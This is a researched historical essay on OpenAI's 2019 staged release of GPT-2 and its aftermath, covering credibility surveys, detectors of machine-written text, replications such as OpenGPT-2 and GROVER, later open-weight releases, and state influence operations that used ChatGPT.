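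This also tested the controlled access that Zelikman had proposed. OpenAI opened a programme for academics with very few places and soon had tens of thousands of applicants. Even those admitted could not inspect the network itself. Giansiracusa (2022), in *In the Name of Openness*, called GPT-3 "application open but research closed". He also doubted that the API kept anyone from producing disinformation, since the cheapest version produced around 10,000 words for a penny.

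OpenAI later offered evidence that keeping control of its models had been useful. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its later models. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where the company couldn't monitor them. This technical point is sound, though OpenAI had an interest in making it.

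In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3. Meta gave the weights, the training code and a daily log of the training to academics, industrial laboratories, and people in government and civil society. This was much more than OpenAI had offered, but less than the public release Zhang had wanted for GPT-2.

### What the GPT-2 decision caused

GPT-3 stayed closed, but this does not show that the GPT-2 decision was the reason. The most detailed evidence comes from Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with people in AI research. One OpenAI employee told him that putting models behind an API was "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". But a senior colleague recalled that the API began as an internal research tool, and that staff then saw it might make a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion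 in OpenAI in 2019, and the colleague said the company had "a slight incentive to try and make some money".

OpenAI listed money first among its reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it. Its experience with GPT-2 probably influenced how it controlled that access, but a company that needed revenue would have had good reason to sell access anyway. OpenAI had also said in its charter, before it announced GPT-2, that it expected to publish less. It belatedly released the full GPT-2, as Zhang had urged, but still kept GPT-3 closed.

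Larger models were harder to copy, which made it easier to keep them closed. Others had copied GPT-2 within months, but when Shevlane finished his account in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, there was still no open version of GPT-3 of the same size. The nearest attempt he described, by the volunteer group EleutherAI, had 20 billion parameters. The barrier that Howard had put at $100,000 had risen to millions of dollars and a team of skilled engineers.

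It is harder to establish whether other companies followed OpenAI's example. Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later charted how developers released models from 2018 to 2022. Solaiman found that developers released models openly until GPT-2 and restricted them more afterwards, especially powerful models from large companies. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed relatively open. The timing fits Zhang's fear. But models also became more expensive, more capable and more valuable as products in those years, and any of these changes could have led a company to keep them closed. Google and its sister company DeepMind accounted for most of the fully closed systems, and they had their own commercial reasons for withholding them.

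OpenAI's secrecy also provoked some people to be more open. EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3 so that researchers with little money could study it. Giansiracusa interpreted the "O" in OPT, which stands for "Open", as a jab at OpenAI.

### Open weights since 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Commercial competition seems to have played a large part in the decision. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called the release a strategic response to open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. After DeepSeek's success that January, Sam Altman had admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, along with the training data and methods behind them.

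This time OpenAI published the kind of risk assessment that EFF had found missing in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. The fine-tuned model stayed below the level OpenAI classes as high capability. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method.

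By late 2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The gap is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the leading open model, GLM-5.3, at least six months behind.

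Zhang's fear came true for the most advanced models but not for the whole field. Anyone can now download and fine-tune a model far stronger than GPT-2, although running the largest ones takes expensive hardware. Checking how a company made one is harder. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

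## The staged release of 2019 and what it showed

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, with a larger model each time. In May it began calling this a "staged release" and adopted a policy of sharing the unreleased models with selected research groups.

| Date in 2019 | Model published (parameters) | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | technical paper, sampling code |
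| May | 355 million | sample texts from the larger models, part of the WebText training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | a report on the release, a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | an updated report, a more accurate detector |

In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model "in a few months", unless it changed its mind because of its partners' findings or because people misused the 774-million-parameter model. This came closer to what Zhang had been willing to accept, a delay with a fixed date, but OpenAI still named no date.

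The partners were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The arrangement resembled one Eric Zelikman had proposed in February. The template published by Solaiman and colleagues barred partners from passing the model on and required them to report to OpenAI every four weeks and to send it any paper 30 days before submitting to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper, but only on safety grounds. The research was therefore not fully independent, although some of its findings were inconvenient for a company about to release the model.

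OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model in November. Readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model, which was already public. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it wanted to help researchers detect GPT-2's output. Others had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release to learn from. Solaiman and colleagues added that people were using the smaller models for harmless purposes such as completing code and correcting grammar. They also conceded that secrecy would no longer work, because a motivated group could build the model from the published description.

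Most of the training data stayed private. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that OpenAI had published about 260,000 documents from WebText, roughly 3% of its 8 million pages.

### How credible readers found the text

Zhang had argued that GPT-2 contradicted itself too often to be useful to a forger. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested this on readers. In their first survey, they gave the three larger models the opening of a New York Times article, generated about 20 continuations with each, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers judged the 355-million model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They judged stories from the other two models, both larger, credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real Times articles. The gap was wider in one group of readers whose results OpenAI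 quoted in August, at 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the Times.

Picking the best stories by hand favored GPT-2, but a propagandist could do the same. For spam or mass commenting, nobody would have time to choose, so Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of a Times report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

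The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. A score of 6.91 means an average answer of just under 3 out of 4. The 355-million model scored statistically significantly lower than the two larger models, but the difference between those two was not significant.

OpenAI relied on that small difference when it released the full model. The full model's advantage lay mainly in its best output, so the average may understate its value to someone who selects the best stories. Nineteen readers gave the full model perfect marks, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. With 200 readers per model, however, a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

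The readers' comments bear more directly on Zhang's argument. Many could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected "fake news", but none suggested that a machine had written it. One reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others noticed inaccuracies or missing sources but still rated the story by how plausible it seemed. One wrote, "Sounds like something Trump would let happen." Kreps and McCain found that believability affected the ratings more than accuracy did, because people tended to explain errors away.

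Zhang was right that GPT-2 made such errors, but they protected readers less than he expected, as Zelikman had predicted. Still, the survey also supports Zhang's view that the public knew too little about such programs, because the readers who never considered that a machine might have written the text were the people he wanted to warn.

The survey is limited evidence of harm. All the follow-up stories concerned one distant event that few readers could check, and calling a story credible in a paid survey doesn't mean that someone would share it or change their mind because of it. The follow-up also has no score for a real article, so it is hard to say how good 6.91 is.

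### Detecting machine-written text

OpenAI built its November detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from real web pages. The detector was right about 95% of the time on the full model's text, which OpenAI judged too low for it to work alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a system in use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time.

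Most text online, at least in 2019, came from people. Suppose a site receives a million comments and a machine wrote 1% of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written comments, but it would also flag 49,500 comments written by people. More than four in five of its flags would be wrong. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time would catch 9,990 machine-written comments and wrongly flag 990 others.

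OpenAI's 95% accuracy also came from fairly long passages. Accuracy passed 90% only once a text reached about 70 words, and many of the fake comments that worried Zelikman would be shorter. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected websites to keep relying on metadata, such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism found that fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 could produce propaganda consistent with extremist ideologies. An existing detector missed most of this text, but it almost never flagged human writing. The centre's researchers therefore thought that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred would justify suspicion of an account or network.

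These results partly support Zhang's claim that defenders needed the model. Detectors trained on the largest model's text also worked well on text from smaller models, while those trained on small models' text did worse on text from large ones. But researchers could train a detector without the model's weights, using the samples of its text that OpenAI had published in May. The lack of weights mainly hindered researchers who wanted to fine-tune the full model as an attacker might and study the result.

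### The search for misuse

OpenAI monitored public websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but no code to carry them out. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The participants showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI thought the press coverage in February had prompted their interest. If so, publicity meant to warn the public had also led some people to consider misusing the model, though apparently with little result.

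This method could reveal amateurs who talked in public but, as Solaiman and colleagues said, not what intelligence services or sophisticated criminals were doing. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but not what came of it. Jeremy Howard had thought governments were the most likely to misuse the model seriously. If he was right, OpenAI's monitoring was weakest for the most dangerous users.

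Low misuse during the nine months of staged release also does not show that OpenAI could safely have published everything in February. Until November, the people OpenAI was watching could not download the full model. Misuse might have stayed low because GPT-2 was of little use to them, or because the most useful version was unavailable when public interest was highest. The months after November are a better test, since anyone could then use the full model. But by then researchers had built detectors, the novelty had worn off, and other large models were available, so even a lack of misuse would not show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model immediately.

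### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their models private, and two attempts by students became public.

In June Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2, using free computing power from Google. He planned to publish it on 1 July, partly because he thought this would make people take online misinformation more seriously, a view close to Zhang's. He invited readers to change his mind. OpenAI staff talked with him for an hour without changing it, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later persuaded him not to publish. Leahy still doubted that GPT-2 itself was very dangerous, but he came to think that someone would eventually build a model that was, and that researchers should by then be used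 to respecting one another's safety concerns.

His model also performed poorly. In an *Addendum* to his explanation, Leahy gave its perplexity on the LAMBADA test as 109, against 8.6 for OpenAI's full model and 35 for the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so differences in the training set-up were enough to cause the poor result. He withheld the model anyway, because someone might have improved it more cheaply than starting afresh and because publishing it would have undermined his argument.

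Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University replicated GPT-2 in August. They described themselves as two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling. They rebuilt the dataset by collecting pages linked on Reddit, adapted code that another research group had published, and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Google provided the cloud computing for training, which was worth about $50,000, the same as Howard's first guess of the cost in February.

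Gokaslan and Cohen published their model, OpenGPT-2, because they thought many others could do the same and because large language models were then the best tool for recognising generated text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it prevented replication. Their dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use after the dispute, and by 2025 people had downloaded it more than 4 million times (Brook, *AI's Robin Hood*, 2025).

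OpenAI's refusal to release the full GPT-2 kept the public from having a model of this size and quality for about six months. The delay was longer than the month or two Zachary Lipton had expected any strong group to need, and it gave researchers time to run the first surveys and build detectors. Withholding the full GPT-2 for about two more months after OpenGPT-2 came out probably achieved much less.

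### Laboratories that copied the caution

Other developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019, as Zhang had feared. Hugging Face held back the large version of a conversational model, and AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence published the smaller versions of GROVER, a model that both writes and detects fake news articles, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it.

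Rowan Zellers, who led the work, explained the decision in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, with feedback from Zhang. He considered the danger limited because GROVER could not reliably write a whole article that would pass as human, and a propagandist would have to work hard to keep it on message. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could afford to build something better. Researchers also needed the weights to study attacks and defences. But Zellers disliked vetting every applicant, which took time and left his team to make up the rules alone. He wanted the research community to agree on the rules, perhaps by letting a paper's reviewers vote on whether its authors should publish the model.

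Zhang's case for release drew on an experiment in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues. GROVER, the paper's text generator, told its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors reached 73%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that publishing strong generators would help people defend against them. OpenAI's later work weakens this argument. RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did, so the best detector need not be the program that wrote the text.

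On 17 September the team publicly released the largest GROVER. In a notice with the *Grover* code, they explained that several months had passed and other large language models were now public, so full release would do little harm. OpenAI gave partly the same reason seven weeks later. Each release made the next one easier to justify, so developers held models back only as long as their competitors did.

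For GROVER, at least, following OpenAI's example only delayed its release by a few months. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been very useful for GPT-2, which others could easily copy, but that it gave later projects an alternative to publishing everything at once. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, applauded the intent but doubted that it had needed so much fanfare.

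### What the people involved concluded

Five years after the decision, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better models, much later than he had expected, and with less serious effects so far. The most disruptive use was producing low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed as malicious.

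Clark thought OpenAI had made a mistake by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Few wrongdoers had comparable skills, and misuse spread only when products such as ChatGPT made the models easy to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had run too few experiments. The survey on fake news articles gave people something concrete to discuss, but OpenAI had no such evidence about impersonation.

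He also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That fits Gokaslan and Cohen, whose post was subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". Clark named GROVER as an example, but it fits less well because its makers had partly followed OpenAI's approach.

Clark doubted that anyone could have kept models like GPT-2 scarce for long. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost up to $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 in 2024. Simon Willison quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who reported in January 2026 that he could train a model at least as good as GPT-2 in about three hours for $73. Karpathy put the original cost at $43,000, so by his figures the cost fell nearly 600-fold in seven years.

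Clark's former colleagues disagree about whether OpenAI was too cautious. In March 2025 OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 "outsized caution" and linked it to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who helped make the decision, denied that this belief played any part. He thought OpenAI was using the episode to suggest that people who raise concerns must first produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Clark, by contrast, drew the lesson that strong claims about danger need strong evidence.

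### Influence operations since then

In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Governments and their proxies have nevertheless used its models for the purposes it feared in 2019. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, described the astroturfing that Zelikman had predicted, in which accounts, probably from China, generated social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.

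OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, describes a more elaborate case. OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under the names of invented journalists. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The Russian operation was the first OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

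Machine-written propaganda was only part of the Russian operation. Its members used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also used it to forge leaked documents, but that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. The operation's high rating is therefore weak evidence of how much the AI contributed.

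OpenAI's reports cover only its own service, so they cannot show how much misuse open models now make possible.
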